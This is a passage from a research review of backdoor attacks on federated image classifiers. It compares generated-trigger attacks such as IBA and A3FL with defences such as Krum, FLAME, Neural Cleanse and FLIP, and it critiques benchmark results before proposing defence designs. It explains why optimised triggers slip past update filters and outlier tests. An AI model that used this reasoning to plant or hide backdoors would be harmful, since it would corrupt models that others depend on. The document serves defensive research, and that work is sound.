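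A planted response might also last longer as the model changes, but the usual measure can't show this for generated triggers. By Dao and colleagues' lifespan measure, IBA and A3FL both lasted 299 rounds on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, practically the whole period they tracked. But a trigger that already scores 60% on a clean model could stay above the measure's 50% threshold after the planted response has disappeared, so its lifespan wouldn't measure how long the backdoor lasted. FTA's figures are a little more informative because they show a decline. About 500 rounds after the attack began, its backdoor accuracy had fallen from much higher levels to 73% on Fashion-MNIST and 37% on Tiny ImageNet. Honest training may have erased part of the backdoor, or the global model may have moved away from the one the generator was trained on.

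Finally, the attacker may want to fool models that it never receives, such as another client's personalised copy. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) examines a related problem with image encoders, networks that turn pictures into features for other developers to build on. It compares four triggers on an encoder trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on another dataset. Several could reach a high ASR during poisoning, but only the one optimised across multiple simulated rounds of fine-tuning kept it after fine-tuning. The result shows that the choice of trigger largely decides whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. It doesn't show how much poisoning contributes, because the encoder was poisoned in every case.

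### What cleaning the updates cannot fix

Suppose a generator has an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% on a clean model and 100% on an attacked one. If a server rejects every malicious update, the ASR will still be 60%. The defence would look like a failure if this were compared with zero, even though it removed the entire backdoor. A defence that lowers the ASR to 62% has removed 38 of the 40 percentage points that poisoning added, or 95%.

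Defence results for generated triggers therefore need to include the trigger's success rate on a clean model. Without it, a reader can't tell whether an attack still works because the filter let poison through or because the trigger doesn't need any. The same applies to repairs such as fine-tuning on clean data, which may even reinforce the features that a trigger like Bad-PFL's uses.

Dao and colleagues observe that existing aggregation rules have no mechanism for making the global model itself more robust to optimised triggers, and they call this an important direction for research. The obvious approach is adversarial training, in which clients train on perturbed images with the correct labels.

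## Why do the defences miss generated triggers when tested on equal terms?

Published tests of federated backdoors differ in almost everything that affects the result. In some, the attacker takes part in one round and sends a scaled update. In others, a malicious client takes part every tenth round, or every malicious client takes part in every round. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run attacks and defences under the same conditions.

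The main image test splits CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the server picks 10 clients at random each round. Honest clients first train the model for 2,000 rounds, by which point it has converged at 74.0% accuracy. They then train it for another 300 rounds with the defence switched on, because a rule such as norm clipping changes how the model learns and how large ordinary updates are. The attack then lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. The malicious clients can share a trigger, but each has its own data, whereas several earlier studies gave them all the same dataset.

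The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Defence | Fixed patch | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 60.5 | 100.0 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6 | 17.2 | 100.0 |

IBA also reached 100.0% under the other eight defences tested, including the median, RFA and DeepSight. But several of these defences fail against the fixed patch too, which did better under FLAME, BackdoorIndicator, RFA, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold than with no defence. Krum and Multi-Krum are the clearest cases of defences that stop a patch but miss a generated trigger.

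RLR was the only defence that kept IBA's average ASR below 100%, although the ASR still reached 100% in at least one round. The average of 60.8% is close to the 60% that optimised triggers could reach before any poisoning, so RLR may have removed most of what the malicious clients added. However, when honest clients trained a model from scratch with no attack, accuracy was 27.9% under RLR, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging.

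### Catching the updates does not stop the attack

For defences that discard updates, BackFed also records recall, the share of malicious updates that the filter caught. The figures are percentages.

| Filter | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, A3FL | CIFAR-10, IBA | FEMNIST, patch | FEMNIST, A3FL | FEMNIST, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSight | 10.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 31.4 |
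| RFLBAT | 36.2 | 36.3 | 35.2 | 23.5 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 26.3 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6 | 93.5 | 99.3 | 42.7 | 32.1 | 36.5 |
| FLDetector | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 21.1 |

In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, only DeepSight's recall falls sharply against A3FL and IBA, and it was already poor. This mostly contradicts their claim that the defences' precision and recall fall to "near-random or ineffective levels" against these attacks. Multi-Krum catches 83.0% of the malicious updates with a patch trigger and 81.8% with IBA's, yet the ASR rises from 12.2% to 100%.

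With 10% of clients malicious and 10 clients selected per round, the attacker sends about 300 updates over the attack. Multi-Krum accepts about 51 of them with the patch and 55 with IBA. In the rounds that contain an attacker, it lowers the malicious share of the accepted updates from about 15% to 3% in both cases. Four extra updates can't plausibly explain an 88-point difference in ASR. Either each accepted IBA update has a far larger effect than an accepted patch update, or IBA's trigger barely depends on the updates.

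In this version of Multi-Krum, the server also knows how many of each round's updates are malicious, which a real server would not know, and rejects exactly that number. If it still lets IBA through, a server that has to guess the number is unlikely to do better.

BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of IBA's updates by rejecting nearly every client, and the attack still succeeded every time. At that detection rate, only about two poisoned updates would have got through in 300 rounds. Its precision, the share of rejected updates that were malicious, was 13.5%. A filter that rejected all ten clients in every attacked round would have a precision of about 15%. In rounds without an attacker, BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.1% of the honest updates.

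Rejecting almost all updates may help IBA, because the global model then changes little from round to round and the attacker can keep training the generator against a nearly stationary target. A3FL had the same opportunity but reached only 17.2%, although about 20 of its updates should have been accepted. Its trigger is a patch with 75 adjustable values on a colour image, while IBA can adjust all 3,072. This suggests that, on CIFAR-10, A3FL depends heavily on poisoning and IBA depends on it very little. A clean-model control for IBA would test this.

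FLAME fails differently, by rejecting mostly honest clients. Only 4.1% of the updates it rejected in the patch experiment were malicious, which is much worse than choosing at random. Those rejections raised the malicious share of the accepted updates from about 15% to 23% in the attacked rounds, which would explain why the patch scored 84.2% under FLAME and 58.2% with no defence. FLDetector's figures are identical for every attack on CIFAR-10, so its decisions apparently did not depend on the trigger.

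FLAME and Multi-Krum detect almost none of IBA's malicious updates on FEMNIST. FLAME's recall drops from 69.4% with the patch to 1.3%, and Multi-Krum's from 26.3% to 0.2%. The server samples 30 clients per round, about three of them malicious, so rejecting three updates at random would catch about 10% of the malicious ones. Multi-Krum catches far fewer, which means IBA's updates lie closer to the other updates than honest ones do. Qiao and colleagues hoped for this behaviour in FTA, where using a trigger that fits the model means training has to change the model less. Some learned triggers are still detected, since DeepSight caught 93.7% of A3FL's updates, the same as for the patch.

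Update filters therefore fail against IBA for two separate reasons. On FEMNIST they don't detect its updates, and on CIFAR-10 the attack works even though the best filter detects most of its updates.

### Trigger inversion and the missing outlier

Trigger inversion examines the finished model, so the size and direction of updates can't explain its failures. BackFed doesn't test trigger inversion, because the method needs clean images and the benchmark's server has none.

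Neural Cleanse flags a class only if its patch is unusually small compared with those of the other classes. In the earlier example, a patch of size 9 among nine much larger ones scored 6.6, far above the threshold of 2.

Now suppose that the attacker can target every class, and the ten patches have sizes 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11. The median is 9, and the median distance from it is 1. After the standard correction, the smallest patch scores

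$$\frac{9-7}{1.4826 \times 1} = 1.35$$

Neural Cleanse therefore flags nothing, even though a patch of size 7 is smaller than the one it detected before. Its search worked for every class, but its comparison among classes failed because no normal class was left to serve as a reference.

The test breaks down once half the classes are targets, so the attacker doesn't need to target all ten. With four targets of patch sizes 7, 8, 9 and 10 and six normal classes between 80 and 100, the median falls among the normal classes, and all four targets stand out. With five targets, the median falls between the two groups, at about 45 if the smallest normal patch is 80. Every patch is roughly equally far from that median, and none reaches the threshold.

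Generated triggers can also defeat Neural Cleanse's search, because it looks for one pattern that works on every image. In the small linear classifier from the section on conditional generators, each pixel can change by $\epsilon$. To turn a dog into a ship, the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, which gains $0.4\epsilon$. To turn a truck into a ship, the attacker darkens both and gains $0.5\epsilon$. A single pattern can't both brighten and darken the second pixel. If it leaves that pixel unchanged, it gains only $0.2\epsilon$ on the dog and $0.3\epsilon$ on the truck. Neural Cleanse would need a larger change to match the attacker's gains, so the ship class would look less suspicious.

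A latent code varies the trigger even when the image and the target stay the same, so no input has a single trigger to recover. This might not make inversion harder, because the search can succeed with any small pattern that sends images to the target class, even if it differs from the attacker's trigger. If the model learns to classify images with thousands of different perturbations as "ship", more small patterns may also work, which would make the search easier.

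The FLAT experiments of Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, and the random triggers that escaped Neural Cleanse in Salem and colleagues' work targeted every class. Isolating the latent code's effect would require running the same generator with and without the code, using a single target class so that the outlier test can work.

### The same defence, opposite scores

Papers report very different results for these defences. On CIFAR-10, for example, the fixed patch has an ASR of 11.2% under FLAME in the FLAT paper and 84.2% in BackFed. For IBA, the figures are 25.6% and 100%.

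*Defending the Edge* (2025), which provides a third set of results, proposes a defence called FeRA and compares it with existing ones. The paper's set-up resembles BackFed's in many ways, but its scores for FLAME are close to FLAT's.

| | FLAT | BackFed | FeRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 4 in all, or 4 of every 10 selected | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100, at most 4 in a round |
| Honest training before the attack | None mentioned | 2,000 rounds, then 300 with the defence | 2,000 rounds |
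| Length of the attack | Up to 400 rounds | 300 rounds | 100 rounds |
| Clients' data | Uneven | Uneven | Even |
| Reported score | One figure | Average of the last 30 attack rounds | One figure |
| Clean accuracy, no attack or defence (%) | 82.5 | 74.0 | 88.7 |
| Patch under FLAME (%) | 11.2 | 84.2 | 12.5 |
| IBA under FLAME (%) | 25.6 | 100.0 | 16.4 |

The two papers' results conflict for Multi-Krum as well as FLAME. In *Defending the Edge*, Multi-Krum is the worst defence and nearly useless, with an ASR of 88.4% for the patch and 87.4% for IBA. In BackFed, it is the best filter against the patch, with an ASR of 12.2%.

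Part of the Multi-Krum gap may come from BackFed giving the server the number of updates to reject. FLAME's gap is harder to explain. FLAT's data is as uneven as BackFed's, so uneven data doesn't seem to be the cause, even though FLAME relies on honest models clustering together. *Defending the Edge* also tested FLAME on uneven data, using Neurotoxin's fixed trigger, and the ASR was 9.3% with mildly uneven data and 14.7% with the most uneven split.

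Another possible explanation is how each group coded FLAME. The defence keeps a majority cluster of clients, and BackFed's version rejected about four of ten in an attacked round, which is consistent with keeping just over half. Which clients it rejects depends on the clustering settings. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning could make their FLAME classify honest updates as malicious, and its precision of 4.1% makes this a serious possibility.

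Other tests of fixed triggers give mixed results. Lian and colleagues report that the aggregation defences they tried filtered out updates from both whole and split patches. *FedBAP* (2025), another defence paper, reports that FLAME fails, as it does in BackFed, with the patch scoring above 95% on both of the paper's measures of attack success. Under Krum, however, the same patch scores 99.6% on one measure and 22.5% on the other.

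IBA's scores conflict in a more basic way. If its generator can reach 60% on a clean model, no update filter should be able to reduce its score to 25.6% or 16.4%. The three papers probably tested different attacks under the same name, perhaps with different perturbation budgets or amounts of generator training. FeRA's comparison shows no advantage for learned triggers, with IBA scoring 93.8% and the patch 94.4% when no defence was used.

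The attack schedule can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Dao and colleagues ran the fixed patch both as a long attack with unscaled updates and as a single-round attack with scaled ones. The trimmed mean allowed 82.6% in the long attack and 0.8% in the single-round attack, because the scaled updates were easy to trim. Krum allowed 5.1% in the long attack and 75.8% in the single-round attack. All the malicious clients took part in that round, and their scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other. Krum favours updates that are close to their nearest neighbours.

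### Errors in the code

Some published scores are also wrong because of programming mistakes. Dao and colleagues found that most attack implementations add the trigger after the software transforms the image. A real attacker can edit the image only before the system transforms it.

The mistake alters how much a given perturbation budget changes the image. Suppose the software subtracts 0.5 from each brightness value and divides by 0.25. A change of 0.1 made after this step corresponds to a change of only 0.025 in the image, so the experimenter would be testing a trigger a quarter as strong as the one the paper describes. With other transformations, the trigger could be stronger than described.

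A3FL's official code has a mistake that favours the attack. It lets the values of triggered images run from −2 to 2, while Dao and colleagues give the valid range as 0 to 1. A value of 2 would be twice as bright as white, which no image can contain. When they corrected the range, A3FL became significantly less effective, though they do not say by how much. (Images transformed as in the example above would legitimately run from −2 to 2, so the criticism depends on A3FL's inputs not having gone through such a step.)

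They also found problems in how two other attacks were tested. The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, miscalculates the distances between clusters in the DeepSight defence, so the attack was tested against a faulty version of it. Neurotoxin used the same data to train and test its backdoor, so its score partly measures how well the model memorised particular images. It also converted only one class into the target, while most studies try to convert every class.

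These findings weaken the older comparisons but don't overturn the ranking of triggers. A3FL still reached 96.9% under plain averaging in BackFed. The benchmark may have its own errors, and Dao and colleagues name the training of trigger generators as one possible source of bugs.

### Does anyone outside the group find the same?

Khoa Doan and Kok-Seng Wong co-wrote IBA, BackFed, FLAT and the *Venomancer* paper by Nguyen and colleagues, so the benchmark that ranks IBA as the strongest attack comes partly from the people who designed IBA. This isn't evidence of bias, and they also criticise IBA in the benchmark. But agreement among these four papers is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be. The papers don't always agree, either. The conflicting FLAME scores of 25.6% and 100% both come from this group, about a month apart.

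*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) is the closest outside test. It studies decentralised federated learning, which has no server. Each of 20 clients exchanges models with 10 neighbours and combines their models with its own, so every client must run the defence itself. Three clients are malicious. They attack from round 30 to round 60, and a quarter of their data carries the trigger. All clients take part in every round, which exposes the honest ones to more poison than BackFed's random sampling does.

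The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for two of the 13 defences they tested. Each figure is from the honest client whose model had the highest ASR. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign images.

| Defence and trigger | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven | GTSRB, even | GTSRB, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, Neurotoxin | 14.8 | 23.9 | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| FLAME, A3FL | 40.0 | 43.6 | 4.7 | 36.4 |
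| FLAME, IBA | 87.4 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 67.9 |
| Multi-Krum, Neurotoxin | 12.8 | 20.5 | 6.0 | 77.3 |
| Multi-Krum, A3FL | 37.0 | 77.6 | 4.9 | 85.1 |
| Multi-Krum, IBA | 77.5 | 79.3 | 4.6 | 84.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the results support BackFed's main finding. The fixed trigger is the least successful attack, A3FL comes next, and IBA gets past all 13 defences, with a success rate of at least 67.7% against each. FLAME does work against the fixed trigger here, as it does in the FLAT paper.

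On GTSRB with even data, IBA's success rate fell to 10% or less under six defences. Bouchiha and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 itself is vulnerable, and suggest that its classes are separated by smaller margins, which an optimised trigger can exploit under any aggregation rule. This fits the idea that IBA's trigger works on CIFAR-10 models with little or no poisoning. On traffic signs, the attack seems to need poisoning, so removing the poison stops it. Bouchiha and colleagues did not check this directly by testing IBA's trigger on a clean model.

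With uneven data, the protection mostly disappeared, and only three of the 13 defences kept IBA's success rate below 50% on GTSRB. Multi-Krum failed there even against Neurotoxin's fixed trigger. When honest models differ widely, a malicious one is harder to tell apart from them, whatever its trigger looks like.

### Small images and simulated clients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tiny images, such as those in CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide, and FEMNIST, which are greyscale and 28 pixels wide. Under the same defence, IBA can score 4.6% on one dataset and 77.5% on another, so results on CIFAR-10 are a weak guide to results on medical scans or road scenes.

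Larger images could favour the attacker. In a linear model, changing every input value by $\epsilon$ can raise a score by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to grow with the number of values. Dao and colleagues give a similar reason for the lower scores of learned triggers on FEMNIST, where small grey images leave less to optimise. But attacking a larger image takes more computation, and the malicious client has to finish in time.

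A server that drops slow clients might never receive updates from IBA's malicious clients, which train their generator until it fools the local model often enough. IBA and A3FL also require malicious clients to share a current trigger or generator by communicating outside the federated system. The simulations assume this communication is instant and has no overhead.

The simulated clients are also unrealistically stable. BackFed's CIFAR-10 population is always the same 100 clients, while real phones join, leave and lose their connection. On BackFed's Reddit task, which has 83,293 users, an attacker would need more than 8,000 accounts to control one client in ten. The attack tested on that task was model replacement with a fixed phrase. The benchmark does not test generated triggers on text, or cover medical records or sensor data collected over time.

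## What would a defence against many targets and changing triggers need?

A full defence would have to keep poison out of the model and also make the model resistant to triggers that work even without poisoning. It would have to do both for every class, because the attacker may not choose a target until training is over.

*Hammer and Anvil* is a thorough attempt to keep backdoors out of the model. It combines a robust aggregation rule, which the server uses throughout training, with fine-tuning on clean data at the end.

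### The gap between two kinds of defence

Fenaux and colleagues describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. With $H$ for the honest clients and $A$ for the malicious ones,

$$\delta = \left\lVert\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\Delta_k\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k\in A}\Delta_k\Big]\ \right\rVert_2$$

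where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance differences in the clients' data.

Filters and robust aggregation work better as $\delta$ grows, because the malicious updates then lie further from the honest majority. With 8 attackers among 20 clients, for example, Krum scores each update by its distance to its 10 nearest neighbours. At most 7 of an attacker's neighbours can be other attackers, so at least 3 are honest, and a large distance to those 3 worsens the attacker's score. Above some deviation $\delta_1$, Krum stops the attack.

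Fine-tuning works better as $\delta$ shrinks, because there is then less to overwrite. Below some deviation $\delta_2$, fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

An attack gets past both defences only if its deviation lies between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. Suppose Krum rejects anything above $\delta_1 = 3$ and fine-tuning removes anything below $\delta_2 = 2$. An attack with a deviation of 2.5 then succeeds. If stronger fine-tuning raises $\delta_2$ to 3.5, no attack can get past both.

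Fenaux and colleagues claim that the combination, "given the right set of parameters, must succeed against any attack". They also point out that a server can remove any backdoor by damaging the model enough, for instance by replacing all its weights with random ones. The claim is therefore only interesting if the gap closes while the model stays accurate. They have experimental evidence for this, but no proof.

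The deviation also describes only a single round, while fine-tuning has to undo what has built up over all of them. Small pushes in the same direction every round can add up to a large change. In their test of norm clipping with 8 attackers among 20 clients, tighter limits delayed the backdoor but never prevented it, and lowered accuracy by up to 20%.

### How few attackers break a single defence

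The tests used CIFAR-10, divided evenly among 20 clients who all took part in every round. The attacker knew the defence and its settings, and saw every honest update before sending its own. It then shifted its update as far toward the backdoor as the defence would accept. Fenaux and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50%.

| Defence used alone | Malicious clients needed, out of 20 |
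|---|---|
| Krum | 1 |
| Norm clipping | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 |
| Median of means | 2 |
| FLAME | 2 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 |

Median of means splits the clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group, and takes the median of those averages for every weight. Multi-Metrics filters updates using several distance measures together. The figures for FLAME and Multi-Metrics come from the paper's 2026 revision.

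Krum chose the lone attacker's update in every round. Accuracy rose because the attacker had blended the average of the honest updates into its own, whereas the update Krum selects normally reflects only one client's training.

The result of fine-tuning depends on the limit the server sets on the length of each gradient. With a limit of 2, one attacker's patch kept an ASR of 87.47%, but in another test limits of 5 and 10 removed a single attacker's backdoor with little loss of accuracy. With 8 attackers, none of the limits worked. A real server would have to choose a limit without measuring the ASR, because it doesn't have the trigger.

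These counts describe a worst case, because an ordinary client doesn't see the other clients' updates, and under secure aggregation even the server doesn't. Hiding the updates protects norm clipping and median of means less, since the attacker only needs to know the rule.

### Results of the combined defence

Fenaux and colleagues then added fine-tuning to several aggregation rules and attacked each pair in eight settings, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 malicious clients using either a patch or a faint blend. The table shows the number of settings in which the ASR ended below 50%, and the range of clean accuracy after fine-tuning, in per cent. Results for each setting are averages of three runs.

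| Rule during training | Stopped, 2,000 clean images | Accuracy | Stopped, 500 clean images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8 of 8 | 69.6–76.2 | 8 of 8 | 57.4–64.4 |
| Norm clipping | 4 of 8 | 83.5–84.4 | 6 of 8 | 68.1–76.1 |
| Median of means | 3 of 8 | 78.4–81.8 | 7 of 8 | 33.0–73.2 |
| Plain averaging | 1 of 8 | 78.2–82.2 | 1 of 8 | 69.4–77.1 |

Only the combination with Krum, called Krum⁺, stopped the attack every time. Its worst result with 2,000 images was an ASR of 36.28%, against 8 attackers using a patch. That counts as a successful defence, though the model still gave the attacker's label to more than a third of the triggered images. With norm clipping or median of means, the combination failed in at least half the settings, so pairing the two kinds of defence isn't enough by itself.

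Using fewer clean images removed more backdoors, which seems counterintuitive. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the model overfits a small set and overwrites more of what it had learned, including the backdoor. The accuracy figures fit that explanation.

The reported accuracy loss from Krum⁺ is at most 4.05 percentage points, but this counts only the loss from fine-tuning, not the loss from Krum itself. In a separate test where Krum blocked an ordinary patch attack, accuracy after fine-tuning was 73.94%, compared with 84.70% for plain averaging without fine-tuning. The full defence therefore lowered accuracy by nearly 11 points.

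Krum⁺ also remained effective when the clients' data was uneven, with accuracy between about 72% and 74%. On MNIST, the ASR after fine-tuning was at most 23.91%, and accuracy was at least 97.39%. But a model trained only on the server's own 2,400 images reached 94.67%, so on MNIST the server would lose less than 3 points of accuracy by training without its clients.

One set of results fits the theory badly. Fenaux and colleagues also tried older attacks, and classed model replacement as a large deviation and Neurotoxin as a small one. Krum alone should then stop model replacement and miss Neurotoxin, while fine-tuning alone should do the reverse. With a patch as the trigger, these were the ASRs, in per cent:

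| Attack | Expected deviation | Krum alone | Fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Large | 100.00 | 6.29 |
| Neurotoxin | Small | 4.17 | 99.04 |

Each defence stopped the attack it was expected to miss. The combination still worked because one of its halves caught each attack, but not for the reason given. The labels are based on each attack's design, and the actual deviations may have been different. Krum may also have selected a malicious update because several attackers sent similar scaled updates, as in BackFed's single-round attack. Either way, a single distance doesn't seem to determine which half of the defence will work.

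All of these attacks used a patch or blended trigger and a single target class. Fenaux and colleagues did not test A3FL, IBA or any attack that lets the attacker choose the target later, so the results don't show that Krum⁺ would stop a generated trigger.

The defence also needs access and data that the server may not have. Krum has to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation, and fine-tuning needs clean images, which Dao and colleagues' threat model excludes. Norm clipping could replace Krum in a system that masks updates, because Fenaux and colleagues now consider the necessary range proofs practical, but norm clipping with fine-tuning failed in half the settings.

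### What fine-tuning cannot remove

Fenaux and colleagues argue that as the deviation shrinks, the fine-tuned model approaches one trained only on clean data. If so, fine-tuning can at best give the server a clean model, which would not stop a generator that can already fool clean models. This conclusion is an inference from their theory, not a result they report.

Their own criterion counts an attack as successful when its ASR is above 50%. On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything, when $\delta$ is zero. A trigger that exceeds 50% without poisoning has no $\delta_2$, because even the smallest deviation leaves a successful attack.

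Bad-PFL's resistance to fine-tuning and IBA's success against BackdoorIndicator are both consistent with this. Krum⁺ might remove everything the malicious clients added and still appear ineffective against IBA.

An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor that resists the repair. Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning in central training, fell from 95.5% to 35.70% in the federated version, with 8 attackers and no aggregation defence. The adaptive attack on Krum⁺ makes the malicious update as large as Krum allows, since a larger change may be harder to erase. It doesn't train the trigger against simulated fine-tuning, the step that made a backdoor last in *Poison-then-Hide*.

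### Newer filters

A better filter could replace Krum and reduce accuracy less. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) describes AlignIns, in which the server examines the direction of each update at several levels of detail and leaves out the suspicious ones. They report that it beats existing defences against various advanced attacks, and they analyse its robustness mathematically. MARS (2025) scores how malicious each client's model appears. In MASA (2025), the server makes each client's model unlearn and looks for models that react differently.

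AlignIns, MARS and MASA all evaluate each client separately, so none of them works if the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates. Fenaux and colleagues designed adaptive attacks on all three in their 2026 revision but did not run them, so the number of attackers needed is still unknown.

*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) checks the clients' encoded images instead of their updates. It is designed for federated prompt learning, in which clients share a frozen copy of CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with text, and learn only a few vectors that go in front of each class name. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding and picks the class whose text has the most similar embedding.

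The attacker in this study learns a faint noise pattern that pushes images toward one fixed class. Since CLIP is frozen, the malicious clients can poison only the prompt vectors. The server first trains a detector on Caltech-101, a dataset unrelated to the clients' task, to tell embeddings of clean images from those of triggered ones. During federated training, each client sends the embeddings of its images, and the server excludes the clients whose embeddings look most suspicious.

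With a quarter of the clients malicious, the share of triggered images that reached the target was as follows, in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Pets | 16.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Textures | 34.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Aircraft | 93.9 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Food | 20.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. These low scores mean that the trigger noise does very little once the server excludes the malicious clients, so the attack seems to depend on poisoned prompts rather than on a weakness CLIP already had.

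However, an obvious weakness of SABRE-FL is that the server relies on each client to send embeddings of the images it trained on. A malicious client could send embeddings of clean images instead. Khan and colleagues also train the detector on the same kind of noise that they use in the attack, so the results don't show that it would recognise the output of a conditional generator. The server must have an upper bound on the number of attackers. It must also see each client's embeddings separately, so the system would expose an encoded version of the clients' images even if it masked the prompt updates. Khan and colleagues argue that embeddings from a frozen network reveal less than gradients do, but acknowledge that methods for extracting data from embeddings are improving.

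### Training honest clients to resist triggers

Adversarial training could make the model less sensitive to triggers. *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of it in which each honest client runs trigger inversion on the global model it receives, using its own images. The client adds the patterns it finds to copies of those images, keeps the true labels, and trains on both the copies and the originals. When the server averages the updates, those from honest clients counteract those from malicious clients.

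Inverting a trigger for every pair of classes would take too long, so each client first searches for one pattern per target class and uses the results to choose which pairs to search. If it has more than five images of each class in a pair, it searches in both directions, for example from dog to ship and from ship to dog. Otherwise it searches only from the class it has.

Once the model is in use, FLIP's other component withholds any answer in which the model's confidence is below a threshold (0.4 on CIFAR-10). In the main test, 4 of the 10 clients in every round were malicious and planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed patch. Zhang and colleagues also tested each component without the other.

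| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.83 | 84.73 | 80.35 | 99.99 |
| Threshold only | 72.90 | 83.13 | 79.68 | 98.53 |
| Training only | 75.31 | 52.47 | 78.76 | 30.67 |
| Both | 71.28 | 22.90 | 72.99 | 17.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the patch trigger still worked on half the images after training against inverted triggers. Most of the remaining improvement came from withholding predictions on images where the model had low confidence. Some of these images are clean, which is why accuracy falls.

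FLIP's result is strong against an attacker who supplies 40% of the updates, but Zhang and colleagues overstate a little when they write that all the existing defences failed in this setting. On MNIST with Krum, the attack success rate was 0.14% and accuracy was 97.59%, both better than FLIP's 1.93% and 96.62%.

The threshold probably wouldn't help much against a generated trigger. The model has low confidence in the target when it sees a patch that honest clients are training against, but a generator is trained specifically to raise that confidence, and an attacker who knows the threshold can keep training until the confidence exceeds it. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about FLIP and adds the inverted triggers to its own poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 this attack failed to plant a backdoor, with an ASR of only 14.02%, but it did considerable harm by reducing accuracy to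 60.08%.

FLIP's formal guarantee doesn't extend to generated triggers. It covers a single-layer model with one honest client and one malicious client, and it requires the recovered trigger to be within a certain distance of the real one. IBA's triggers differ from image to image, so there is no single real trigger to recover. Even when the condition holds, the theorem only ensures that the defence does not lower the model's loss on triggered images, which doesn't guarantee that the attack fails. Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP only against patches and left changing triggers to future work.

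FLIP has a practical advantage that most defences lack. The clients do the extra work, while the server needs no data and treats all updates alike, so nothing in the method prevents it from working with secure aggregation.

The same arrangement could use ordinary adversarial training in place of inverted patches. Each honest client would solve

$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y)} \ \max_{\lVert\delta_x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} \ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta_x),\,y\big)$$

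where $\delta_x$ is a perturbation for the image $x$. The inner problem looks for the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer one trains the model to classify the image correctly anyway. This doesn't depend on the attacker's target, generator or latent code, because any trigger within the budget is one of the perturbations the inner problem searches over. That makes it the most direct answer to arbitrary-target attacks.

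Adversarial training also takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training if a client finds each perturbation with ten steps of projected gradient descent, and that is a lot for a phone. Accuracy on clean images usually falls. The protection applies only to perturbations up to a chosen size. A model trained to resist changes of 8 brightness levels may still fail at the 25.5 levels that FLAT allows, and the limit doesn't constrain a semantic trigger such as a green car. Malicious clients would not do the adversarial training and could use their updates to undo it.

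### Searching for a family of triggers

Arbitrary-target attacks with generated triggers undermine both Neural Cleanse's search for a single pattern and its comparison among classes. A detector designed for them could instead train its own conditional generator against the finished model, and find the smallest budget at which that generator succeeds for each class $t$:

$$\epsilon_t = \min\Big\{\epsilon:\ \max_{\xi}\ \Pr_{x,z}\big[F\big(x+\epsilon\,G_\xi(x,t,z)\big)=t\big]\ \ge\ 0.9\Big\}$$

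The probability runs over clean images of other classes and random codes, and the generator's output lies between −1 and 1.

The detector would then compare each $\epsilon_t$ with the value for a clean model, not with the other classes. Suppose every class requires a budget of about 0.04 in a clean model and 0.01 in the suspect model. Neural Cleanse's outlier test would flag none of the ten classes because their budgets are alike, but each class needs only about a quarter of the budget it needs in the clean model.

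One good trigger per class might be enough to detect a backdoor, so the search could leave out the latent code. The code matters more for repair, because a model trained to ignore a single perturbation for each image may still respond to others. Repair therefore needs examples from across the family of triggers. The search would also need a diversity term that, unlike FLAT's, compares two codes for the same image and target.

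This design is untested, and its weak point is that it needs a clean model, which a federated server doesn't have. The server could train a small model on its own clean images, if it has any, but a weaker model may be easier or harder to fool for reasons unrelated to backdoors. It would also need several such models to learn how much $\epsilon_t$ varies naturally. A failed search proves little, since a better generator might have succeeded. But the method examines only the combined model, so it would work with secure aggregation, and clients could run the search on their own data, as they do in FLIP.

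### What a certificate covers

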